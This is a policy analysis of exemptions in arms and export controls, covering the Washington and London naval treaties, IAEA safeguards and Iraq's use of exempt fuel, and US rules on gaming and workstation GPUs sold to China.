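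Japan had two large carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga, which it declared at 26,900 tons each. That left 27,200 tons of its allowance. In November 1929 it began building a smaller carrier, the Ryujo, designed to weigh about 8,000 tons. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull with almost no armour and a single hangar for 24 aircraft. Because the Ryujo was under the threshold, Japan could build it and still have the whole 27,200 tons for bigger ships.

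One Ryujo made little difference to the naval balance, but ten would have totalled 80,000 tons and almost doubled Japan's carrier force without using any of its treaty allowance. The only real restraints were cost and the poor performance of small carriers.

When a treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total, navies treated the limit as a target. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020) describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", which had the maximum displacement of 10,000 tons and carried 8-inch guns.

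### How the London Treaty closed the gap

The five countries signed the London Naval Treaty in April 1930, when the Ryujo had been under construction for five months. Article 3, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, replaced the old definition with one that covered carriers "whatever its displacement". Japan now had to count the Ryujo and also the Hosho, a small carrier of 7,470 tons that it had completed in 1922:

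| Japanese carriers | Tons counted under the Washington definition | Tons counted under the London definition |
|---|---|---|
| Akagi and Kaga | 53,800 | 53,800 |
| Hosho | 0 | 7,470 |
| Ryujo (design figure) | 0 | About 8,000 |
| Total | 53,800 | About 69,300 |
| Left within 81,000 | 27,200 | About 11,700 |

The new definition cost Japan more than half of its unused allowance. Japan built no more carriers of the Ryujo's type.

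During construction, the navy doubled the Ryujo's planned number of aircraft to 48, which meant adding a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was dangerously top-heavy when it entered service in 1933. After two rebuilds to make it stable and stronger, its standard displacement was about 10,600 tons. Under the old definition, the rebuilds would have ended the ship's exemption.

The London Treaty contained a carrier exemption of its own. Article 3 allowed navies to fit a flight deck to a cruiser without counting it as a carrier, provided that they had not designed or adapted the ship exclusively for that role. This time the negotiators added a cap, in Article 16: no more than 25 per cent of a country's cruiser tonnage could have a deck for landing aircraft. For the United States, with 323,500 tons of cruisers allowed, the most it could convert was:

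323,500 × 0.25 ≈ 80,900 tons

This was enough for eight ships of 10,000 tons. The US Navy studied such designs but never built one. Any it built would have counted against its cruiser allowance, so the exemption allowed it to move tonnage from one category to another but not to enlarge its fleet.

### Small and slow ships

For the first time, the London Treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It therefore needed a lower boundary, or navies would have had to count every patrol boat and supply ship. Article 8, in the print held by the National Library of New Zealand, exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, along with some larger vessels. The exemptions were as follows:

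| Exempt vessels | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Surface warships up to 600 tons | None |
| Surface warships over 600 and up to 2,000 tons | No gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes, and a design speed of no more than 20 knots |
| Auxiliaries, such as supply ships and troop transports, of any size | The same conditions, plus no armour, no equipment for laying mines or landing aircraft, and no more than three aircraft if the ship could launch them |

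Article 8 set no total for any of these groups, but the conditions on the larger ships gave navies little reason to build many of them, except to escort merchant ships or patrol a coast. A ship that could reach only 20 knots could not keep up with a battle fleet, and without torpedoes it posed little threat to a battleship.

The treaty did not limit the speed or armament of ships of up to 600 tons. Japan, whose destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, used this exemption to build the Chidori class of torpedo boats. Each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes on a hull designed to weigh less than 600 tons. In March 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm and most of its crew died. The accident led the navy to check the stability of its other ships, including the Ryujo, and Japan built only four of the roughly twenty boats it had planned. France and Italy also built torpedo boats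 of about 600 tons.

Making a useful warship small enough to fall under the threshold made it a worse ship, so physical limits provided some of the restraint that the treaty's wording did not. Negotiators could hardly have counted on this, because designers eventually learn how much a small hull can carry, and many exempt items lose nothing by being small. For example, a gram of plutonium from a small batch is chemically the same as a gram from a large one.

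### Auxiliaries built for conversion

Japan found a more effective way around the carrier limit in ships that were not carriers when it built them. In the 1930s it built or began five auxiliaries with hulls and internal layouts that would let a shipyard add a hangar and flight deck later:

| Auxiliary | Original role | Name as a carrier | Conversion complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takasaki | Submarine tender | Zuiho | December 1940 |
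| Tsurugizaki | Submarine tender | Shoho | January 1942 |
| Taigei | Submarine tender | Ryuho | November 1942 |
| Chiyoda | Seaplane tender | Chiyoda | Late 1943 |
| Chitose | Seaplane tender | Chitose | January 1944 |

As carriers, the five ships had a combined standard displacement of roughly 58,000 tons, more than two-thirds of the 81,000 tons that the Washington Treaty allowed Japan for carriers. Japan completed all the conversions after the treaties expired at the end of 1936, so none broke a limit. Only the Taigei entered service while the limits still applied, before its conversion.

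The Washington Treaty restricted preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, but had no equivalent rule for a navy's own auxiliaries. Article XIV barred owners from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, apart from strengthening decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The 10,000-ton limit in Article XI did not apply to ships "not specifically built as fighting-ships" but employed on fleet duties, according to the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand. Article 8 of the London Treaty added conditions on what auxiliaries carried, but a builder could meet these conditions and still leave room for a flight deck.

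Japan had expected converting a ship from the reserve to take about three months, but the Taigei's conversion took almost a year because the shipyard had to replace the ship's diesel engines and repair damage from an American air raid. That was still much faster than building a new carrier.

Britain, France and the United States tightened the definition in March 1936, after Japan had left the negotiations. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) no longer counted a ship as an auxiliary if it was designed or adapted primarily to operate aircraft at sea, or if it had more than two devices for launching them. This would have covered the seaplane tenders but done little about a submarine tender with a suitable hull, because the test was still the ship's purpose at the time. The treaty also dropped the limits on total tonnage.

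### Exemptions from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accept them under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, through agreements that follow a model called INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. Paragraphs 36 to 38 of the model cover exemptions, and Iraq's agreement reproduces them as Articles 36 to 38 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iraq and the Agency*, 1973).

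Article 36 exempts three types of material because of their use or composition: gram quantities in measuring instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb. The current US rule, the NRC's *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, lists the same three.

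Article 37 exempts material for any use, up to these totals for the whole country at any one time:

- one kilogram of "special fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- ten tonnes of natural uranium and of depleted uranium with more than 0.5 per cent uranium-235, together
- twenty tonnes of more depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of thorium

The kilogram is a weighted total. Enrichment is the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and the formula for uranium depends on its enrichment, e:

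Uranium at 20 per cent or more: weight × e

Uranium below 20 per cent: weight × 5 × e²

The two formulas agree at exactly 20 per cent, where each gives 0.2. Below that level the squared term makes the counted weight fall quickly, because such uranium needs further enrichment before it is useful in a weapon. If a country used the whole allowance for one material, it could exempt:

| Material | Counted weight of one kilogram | Most that a country could exempt |
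|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 93 per cent | 0.93 kg | 1.08 kg |
| Uranium at 20 per cent | 0.2 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 10 per cent | 0.05 kg | 20 kg |
| Uranium at 3 per cent | 0.0045 kg | 222 kg |

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The exempt kilogram is an eighth of the plutonium amount and a twenty-fifth of the uranium amount.

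The allowance for natural uranium is more generous, since ten tonnes is itself one significant quantity. David Albright, who took part in the inspections of Iraq, assumed 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium per bomb and an enrichment process that left 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in the waste (Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, explains both figures). On those assumptions, ten tonnes would yield:

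10,000 kg × (0.711 − 0.5) ÷ (93 − 0.5) ≈ 23 kg

The allowance is tolerable only because natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb until someone enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor. Both processes need large plants that the country would have to declare, and the country could exempt no more than about a kilogram of the weapon-grade product.

A country has to ask for each exemption, so the IAEA knows what material it has exempted. But Article 37 says the agency "shall" grant the exemption if the country's total exempted material stays within the limits. The agency has no stated power to refuse a request because it distrusts the country or dislikes the intended use.

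Under Article 38, a country that wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material must first arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempt material again. Otherwise an operator could blame a shortage in the safeguarded stock on the exempt stock beside it. The rule does not cover exempt material that is processed and stored separately.

### What Iraq did with exempt fuel

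Iraq used an exemption to practise separating plutonium. The IAEA had exempted one fuel assembly for the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 research reactor, containing 1,200 grams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent. By the formula above, it used up little of the allowance:

1,200 g × 5 × 0.10² = 60 g, or 6 per cent of the kilogram

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material. Iraq left the exempt material out of its April 1991 declarations and presented it in May, when the first inspection team insisted. According to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), Iraq had by then reprocessed the assembly, dissolving the used fuel and chemically separating 2.3 grams of plutonium. Albright dates the work to 1988 and puts the yield at 2.26 grams of plutonium and 920 grams of uranium.

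The same laboratory then separated about 2.7 grams of plutonium from fuel that Iraq had never declared. Iraqi technicians made three fuel elements from natural uranium and irradiated them in the IRT-5000 reactor, which the IAEA inspected twice a year. They temporarily removed the elements so that inspectors would not find them. The two sources of fuel together yielded about 5 grams, although a later inspection report in UN Security Council records puts clandestine production at about 6 grams. Either amount is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms. According to its own chronology, the IAEA removed gram quantities of plutonium from Iraq in September 1991.

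Albright describes only the work on undeclared fuel as a violation of the safeguards agreement. Articles 36 to 38 did not bar Iraq from reprocessing exempt fuel by itself, so the first experiment seems to have used a loophole, but the later ones clearly violated the agreement.

Iraq argued that the amounts were insignificant. According to the record of the IAEA board's September 1991 meeting, *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the German representative, Loosch, replied that the agency might well have exempted three grams if Iraq had reported them. Iraq had not, so he called the excuse invalid. He was right about the agreement, under which a state had to request an exemption. Iraq could not exempt itself afterwards on the grounds that the quantity was small.

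### What a total for the whole country prevents

A national limit on the total exempted stops a government from multiplying small exemptions. If each laboratory in a country could hold one exempt kilogram of plutonium, eight laboratories could supply a significant quantity, and the government could open more. Under Article 37, all eight share one exempt kilogram. The Washington Treaty's threshold applied to each ship separately, so it gave no such protection, and neither do proposed thresholds for small AI clusters.

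In Iraq's case, the total also limited the damage from the loophole. The allowance had room for at most 16 assemblies like the one that Iraq reprocessed. If each had yielded the same amount of plutonium, the result would have been:

16 × 2.26 g ≈ 36 g

This is less than half a per cent of a significant quantity.

But a cap on the amount of exempt material does not limit what people learn from it. Iraq's chemists needed only a few grams to practise the steps of plutonium separation, and their laboratory processed undeclared fuel within about two years. Negotiators could reduce this risk by barring particular uses of exempt material, such as reprocessing, whatever the amount.

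The total also covers only what the government declares. Iraq kept two more irradiated fuel elements on a truck and moved them around to avoid the first three inspection teams. Lowering the exempt limit from a kilogram to a gram would not have revealed them.

Each country also has its own allowance, so eight countries could in principle pool eight kilograms of exempt plutonium. Any country that held more than one kilogram would exceed its limit, but the IAEA would have to find out that the material had moved.

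In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted under paragraph 37, and give inspectors access to those locations. The material otherwise stays outside ordinary safeguards. Under such a rule, Iraq would have had to disclose in 1988 that it was reprocessing the exempt assembly, or lie and risk an inspection.

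## Gaming graphics cards under US export controls

The US exemption for gaming graphics cards applies to each card separately, as the Washington Treaty's threshold for small carriers applied to each ship. A Chinese company can buy one card or a hundred thousand, provided that each has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 and that the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

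### What gaming cards can do for AI

A graphics card draws a game by doing the same short calculations for millions of pixels at once. A neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Since 2018, many of Nvidia's gaming cards have had dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, which games use to run a small neural network that sharpens the image. The cards also run CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which most AI developers know.

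The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, has about a third of the TPP of an H100. It cost $1,599 at launch, when an H100 typically cost more than $25,000, so it was much better value for someone who needed only one chip's worth of computing.

The RTX 4090 is at a disadvantage to the H100 when a job needs many chips. H100s in Nvidia's data-centre servers exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). An RTX 4090 has only the ordinary slot connection of a desktop computer, at 64 GB/s, so in a large training run it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

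Memory is the other main constraint. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). Two H100s with 80 GB each can hold it. With RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB each, it takes six cards, and they must pass data to one another over slow connections. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the number of cards needed but usually lowers quality somewhat.

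Gaming cards also fit badly into servers because many are three or four slots thick and their fans blow hot air around the case instead of straight through it. In 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the software licence for its gaming cards that barred most data-centre use, but a private licence is hard to enforce against a company overseas. Workstation cards, which Nvidia sells for professional desktop computers, often use the same chips with more memory and a slimmer cooler. They suit servers much better, and the exemption covers them on the same terms as gaming cards.

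### How the October 2023 rule sorts chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The RTX 4090 exceeded the performance threshold but fell far short of the bandwidth threshold, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China. Nvidia could also sell the A800 and H800 there, which were data-centre chips with slower connections.

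BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November of that year, dropped the bandwidth condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control, so the RTX 4090 could no longer be exported freely.

The rule also introduced the threshold for performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of advanced silicon. BIS explained that this threshold was "designed to preempt future workarounds". The workaround it had in mind was to buy a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together matched a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, safely below 4,800, but the density would not change:

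15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

3,950 ÷ 203.5 ≈ 19.4

The quarters would still be far above the density of 5.92 at which the strictest category begins. A manufacturer could avoid that category by cutting the design into ten chips of about 1,580 TPP each, just under the minimum of 1,600, but the buyer would then have to package, power and connect ten times as many chips.

Making a chip larger lowers its performance density, so the result depends on which silicon counts towards the area. In its published answers to exporters, BIS (2023) said to exclude high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside a data-centre chip, and to count every layer where logic is stacked on logic. The rule also excludes silicon with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding either that silicon or high-bandwidth memory. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need at least 794 square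 millimetres of advanced silicon to avoid the strictest category, an area close to that of the largest single chip factories can print.

For sales to China, the combined effect was:

| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither designed nor marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Advance notice to BIS |
| TPP from 1,600 to under 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Exempt |
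| TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800, density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Exempt |
| TPP from 1,600 to under 2,400, density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Exempt |

Without the exemption, the density threshold would have covered ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 4070, a mid-range card that sold for $599 in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,860 on 294 square millimetres of silicon. Its density of 6.3 would have put it in the same category as the H100. BIS said it created the exemption because it did not want the new thresholds to cover more and more non-data-centre chips as technology improved.

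### Selling with notice

The notice procedure is called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC. It covers gaming and workstation cards at or above a TPP of 4,800, and the weaker data-centre chips in the table. To use it for a sale to China, an exporter goes through these steps:

1. It obtains a written purchase order, unless it is sending a commercial sample.
2. It notifies BIS before the first shipment. Later shipments under the same order need no further notice.
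3. BIS and other US agencies have 25 calendar days to review the sale.
4. If they raise no objection, BIS issues a confirmation number for the export declaration.

Exporters cannot use NAC for military buyers or military purposes, but the notice requirement does not apply to later transfers inside China. A distributor in Shenzhen could receive cards in an export that BIS had cleared and resell them without notifying BIS, though the ban on military use would still apply.

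NAC gives an exporter less certainty than an exemption. According to Mondaq's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, BIS can still require a licence after receiving a notice, and may consider the quantity, buyer and intended use when deciding. BIS had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips. NAC is close to useless for a shop that sells cards to the public, because the shop would need a purchase order, would have to wait 25 days, and might still be refused.

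In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two. NAC kept the notice requirement for China and other arms-embargoed destinations, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, allowed sales elsewhere without notice.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added questions to the NAC notice. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters would have to state the chip's memory bandwidth, the buyer's approvals over the past 12 months, and whether the chips were going into a cluster. If they were, exporters would also have to give the cluster's total TPP and say whether outside companies would use it. BIS later decided not to enforce much of the rule, and it is unclear how far exporters have had to answer these questions. The questions did not apply to exempt cards, which require no notice.

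### Classifying a chip by its marketing

Below a TPP of 4,800, the rules can treat identical chips differently depending on whether they are marketed for gaming or for data centres. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia made for China, has a TPP of about 4,710 and a die area of 609 square millimetres, giving a performance density of 7.7. It is exempt as a gaming card. If Nvidia advertised a card with the same chip for data centres, that card would need a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

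The seller controls most of the evidence for this classification. Nvidia chooses a card's name, cooler, brochure and target customers. It may be entirely honest, and a thick card with three fans and several display ports really is a gaming product. But "designed or marketed" refers to what the maker did, so the classification stays the same even if a buyer puts ten thousand of the cards into a data center.

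BIS recognised that the wording was loose. In the rule, it asked the public how to define these chips "more specifically" and how to cover only chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems.

It also asked for proposals based on hardware. In one example, up to 256 AI chips could work together at full speed, but the group could send or receive data at no more than 1 GB/s. The chips would identify one another with cryptographic keys stored in tamperproof circuits. Products built this way could be exempt, so the exemption would depend on what a chip could do after the sale.

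Elsewhere in the rule, BIS did use a physical test, warning chip factories to make further checks if a Chinese customer's product would combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 4090's chip has about 76 billion transistors but uses ordinary graphics memory, so it would not trigger the warning. A test for high-bandwidth memory would be easier to apply than one based on marketing, but it would also let through the workstation cards that Chinese companies now want, which carry large amounts of graphics memory.

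By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that its controls on factories would work better if they used measures a factory can verify, such as transistor count and manufacturing process. It had found that some contracts could prevent factories from examining a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance was hard to work out even with the file. The bureau kept the marketing test for gaming cards, although that test is even harder to verify.

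One end-use control still covers exempt cards. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a supercomputer in China. US rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, or 100 at 64 bits, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An RTX 4090D can do about 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the number of cards needed is:

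200,000 ÷ 73.5 ≈ 2,700

That is a formal limit, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and most cards pass through distributors. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and quietly add parts from other suppliers.

### Cards designed to the line

Nvidia responded to the rule with cards made specifically for China. The TPP figures below come from its advertised speeds. For its RTX 40 and 50 cards Nvidia advertises the speed for sparse matrices, which is twice the dense speed that the US formula uses, so the figure has to be halved before multiplying by the bit length. For the RTX 5090, advertised at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, this gives:

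3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,700

| Card | On sale from | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | About 5,280 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D | January 2024 | About 4,710 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | About 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | About 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | About 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

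All three Chinese versions have a TPP between 98 and 99 per cent of the control threshold. To make the 4090D, Nvidia disabled about 11 per cent of the RTX 4090's processing cores and left its memory unchanged. For the 5090D, Nvidia kept all of the RTX 5090's cores and memory and reduced only its speed at AI arithmetic, by about 29 per cent, which had almost no effect on gaming performance.

Nvidia could have tried to keep selling the full RTX 4090 in China by sending notices under NAC. It designed a slower card instead, which suggests that it valued an exemption it could rely on more than the tenth of performance it gave up.

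Nvidia probably made the V2 in response to a limit that was not in the October 2023 rule. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China any chip that matched the memory or interconnect bandwidth of the H20, a data-centre chip. Reuters later put the memory bandwidth threshold at 1.4 terabytes per second, and the 5090D was well above that. For the V2, Nvidia removed a quarter of the memory chips. Each memory chip has its own connection to the processor, so this cut both memory and bandwidth by a quarter, which left the V2's bandwidth 4 per cent below the threshold.

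None of this was improper, because a published threshold defines what a manufacturer may sell. But BIS should expect exempt cards to be as powerful as the threshold permits, and to remain so as older, weaker models leave the market.

### Cards rebuilt for servers

TPP does not depend on memory, so an owner can add memory to a card without affecting whether it was exempt. Chinese workshops have done this with the RTX 4090 and 4090D. They remove the processor from its board, solder it to a new board with twice the memory, usually 48 GB, and fit a slimmer cooler that pushes air out of one end. The modified card can hold larger models and fits into an ordinary server.

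By April 2025, Chinese AI companies were selling off rebuilt 4090Ds with enlarged memory that had been running in their servers, according to Astera's *Китайские ИИ-компании начали продавать RTX 4090D на фоне падения спроса*, from a Russian computer-trade site. Data-centre use had fallen to as little as 20 per cent, and the cards sold for up to $5,500. This is thin evidence for the scale of the practice. Buyers outside China have obtained and tested such cards, but there seems to be no reliable count of them.

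The rebuilding fixes two of the three handicaps of gaming cards, their small memory and poor fit in a server, but the links between cards remain slow. It also shows the limits of a rule based on what the maker designed, because the workshop turned the card Nvidia sold into a different product and never had to classify anything.

### A million cards in a year

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year. Its sources were people in the industry, and the reply it quoted from Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed the number. *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, an account of the report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes the cards as ordered in its headline and as purchased in its text, so the total may include some that had not arrived.

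The companies were short of chips even though China's production of AI chips had more than doubled. Supply was expected to reach 3.5 million in 2026, including about a million made abroad, but demand was well over five million. Most of the cards that filled the gap were RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. In most kinds of computing they were slower than China's best chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Companies wanted them partly because they ran CUDA, Nvidia's software, which most Chinese companies had used before they had to learn Huawei's alternative.

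Buyers used gaming cards for simpler AI work such as "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt before it starts to answer. During prefill the chip can process the whole prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters. The later stage, in which the model writes the answer piece by piece, depends more on memory bandwidth. A card with good arithmetic performance and moderate memory therefore suits prefill, and using it for this leaves better chips free for other work, possibly including training.

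Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes the cards as compliant with US export controls. That does not hold for all three models:

| Model | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Not exempt: its TPP of about 6,700 is 40 per cent over the line, so a seller needs a notice under NAC or a licence |
| RTX Pro 5000 | Exempt as a workstation card, with a TPP a little over 4,000 |
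| RTX Pro 6000D | Apparently exempt as a workstation card: Nvidia designed it to meet the US limits |

The RTX 5090s have a few possible explanations. Nvidia or its distributors may have sent notices that BIS accepted, although no public record of this has appeared. The Financial Times' sources may have used "RTX 5090" loosely for the Chinese versions. Or smugglers and foreign resellers may have supplied the cards, in which case the sales were violations and did not rely on the exemption. The last is plausible because restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, as Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports. Without a breakdown by model, nobody can tell how much of the million the exemption accounts for.

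Buying through a foreign subsidiary would not have made the RTX 5090 exempt. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for controlled chips wherever the companies are located, unless a licence exception applies. According to Holland & Knight (2026), this requirement covers both the strictest category of chips and the one below it.

The other two models were exempt only because Nvidia classed them as workstation products. Both use large chips of the same design as the RTX 5090's, with about 750 square millimetres of silicon. If Nvidia had marketed the RTX Pro 5000 for data centres, its density of about 5.5 would have required a notice. For the RTX Pro 6000D, a TPP above 4,440 would have required a licence:

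750 × 5.92 = 4,440

There is some reason to doubt that classification. Income Magazine's *China le-a spus companiilor sale de tehnologie să nu mai cumpere*, which also relayed Financial Times reporting, said that several Chinese companies had planned in 2025 to order tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. A product that server suppliers test for internet companies looks much like a data-centre product, however it is marketed. But BIS has not defined the term or publicly challenged Nvidia's reading.

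Nvidia's next card, the RTX Pro 5500, may test the exemption further. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million. One source said that Nvidia's partners might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards across all the Chinese orders. The six million is also a poor measure of real demand, because companies that expect rationing tend to order more than they need.

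### China's own restrictions

Chinese authorities have at times tried harder than the United States to keep exempt cards out of China. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Chinese officials had concluded that domestic chips were as good as the Nvidia models that US rules allowed.

Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese customs officials added the RTX 5090D V2 to their list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, during President Trump's state visit to China. Nvidia had made the card for Chinese gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers were buying it too. Beijing was also withholding approval for purchases of the H200, a much stronger chip that Trump had agreed to let China buy.

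The shortage seems to have weakened these bans, which were meant to protect Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. If the million-card figure is roughly right, companies kept buying the RTX Pro 6000D after the regulator's order. By October 2026 regulators were asking companies whether they really needed the RTX Pro 5500, and an executive at one of them told the Financial Times that the honest answer would be yes.

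### Do the reasons for the exemption still hold?

The first argument for the exemption is the size of the market. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and BIS expected to receive 3,000 notices under NAC alone. Requiring licences for cards down to the RTX 4070 would have multiplied that number and added very little security. Enforcement would have been hopeless because the cards fit in a suitcase.

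The industry also argues that lost sales help foreign competitors. SIA (2024), the US chip makers' trade association, put American semiconductor exports at $61.1 billion in 2022 and asked for narrowly tailored controls. Nvidia told the Financial Times that Chinese makers of workstation chips and graphics cards had seen "unprecedented growth" since 2022. The argument has some force over ten years but less now, because Chinese factories cannot meet existing demand, and a buyer who could not get an RTX Pro 5000 would often have to go without.

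Whether the cards are too weak to matter depends on the purpose of the control. BIS wrote the thresholds to catch chips useful for training advanced AI, and gaming cards are still poor at that. A million cards at the limit would have the TPP of about 300,000 H100s, but much of that would go unused in a single training run because the links between the cards are slow. If training is the only concern, buying the cards for inference does not defeat the rule's purpose and is not a loophole. But BIS also cited China's deployment of AI models as a reason for the controls. On that broader view, companies are using the exemption to obtain much of what the rule was meant to deny them.

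The mass-market argument does not apply to workstation cards, which cost $11,400 each. Gamers do not buy them, and three internet companies do not need three million of them for professional desktop computers. Even for gaming cards, AI demand may be driving out the customers the exemption was meant to protect. Tom's Hardware found the RTX 5090, which has a list price of $1,999, at only three resellers, for at least $7,199.

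BIS could keep the exemption for ordinary buyers and require a notice for large orders. It could use the existing NAC procedure, in which it already considers quantity, and a few companies account for much of the demand. A buyer could split its orders among distributors to stay under the limit, so BIS would have to add up each final owner's purchases. That is harder than checking a chip's specifications on a data sheet, but requiring notices for large orders would affect far fewer people than lowering the TPP threshold.

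## Chips with reduced bandwidth or computing power, and inference chips

The exemption for gaming cards depends on how a company designs and markets a chip. A regulator can instead base the exemption on measured performance and exempt chips with low bandwidth or computing power. Buyers could use these chips to run AI models but would struggle to train new ones.

US rules have let Nvidia sell two such kinds of chip to China. For about a year from October 2022, it could sell powerful chips that exchanged data slowly. From 2024, it sold a chip with low computing power but fast memory. Neither kind was formally exempt, but falling below a threshold in the rules had the same effect.

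### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per model parameter. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can process a prompt, the step called prefill, for which Chinese companies use gaming cards. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate the answer. When generating an answer for a single user, a chip spends nearly all of its time reloading the parameters from memory.

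The least time per token is the size of the model divided by the memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. On the H20, the fast-memory chip that Nvidia made for China, this gives:

70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds, or about 57 tokens per second

The arithmetic for that token would take the H20 less than half a millisecond. The same calculation for the H100, and for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, shows how differently the two chips perform:

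| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Least time to write one token | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Least time to read the prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The H20 generates text slightly faster than the H100 but takes almost seven times as long to process a prompt. Training is similar to processing a prompt, because the chip already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once.

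A company with many users can load the parameters once and write a token for each user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and 295 on the H100. Long conversations raise these numbers, because the chip also has to reread stored results for every earlier token, separately for each user. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts this storage at 328 kilobytes per token for one 72-billion-parameter model, so a conversation of 30,000 tokens adds almost 10 GB. Writing is slower than reading even with heavy sharing. The Chinese company DeepSeek gets about 4,026 tokens per second from each chip when reading new text and 1,850 when writing, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

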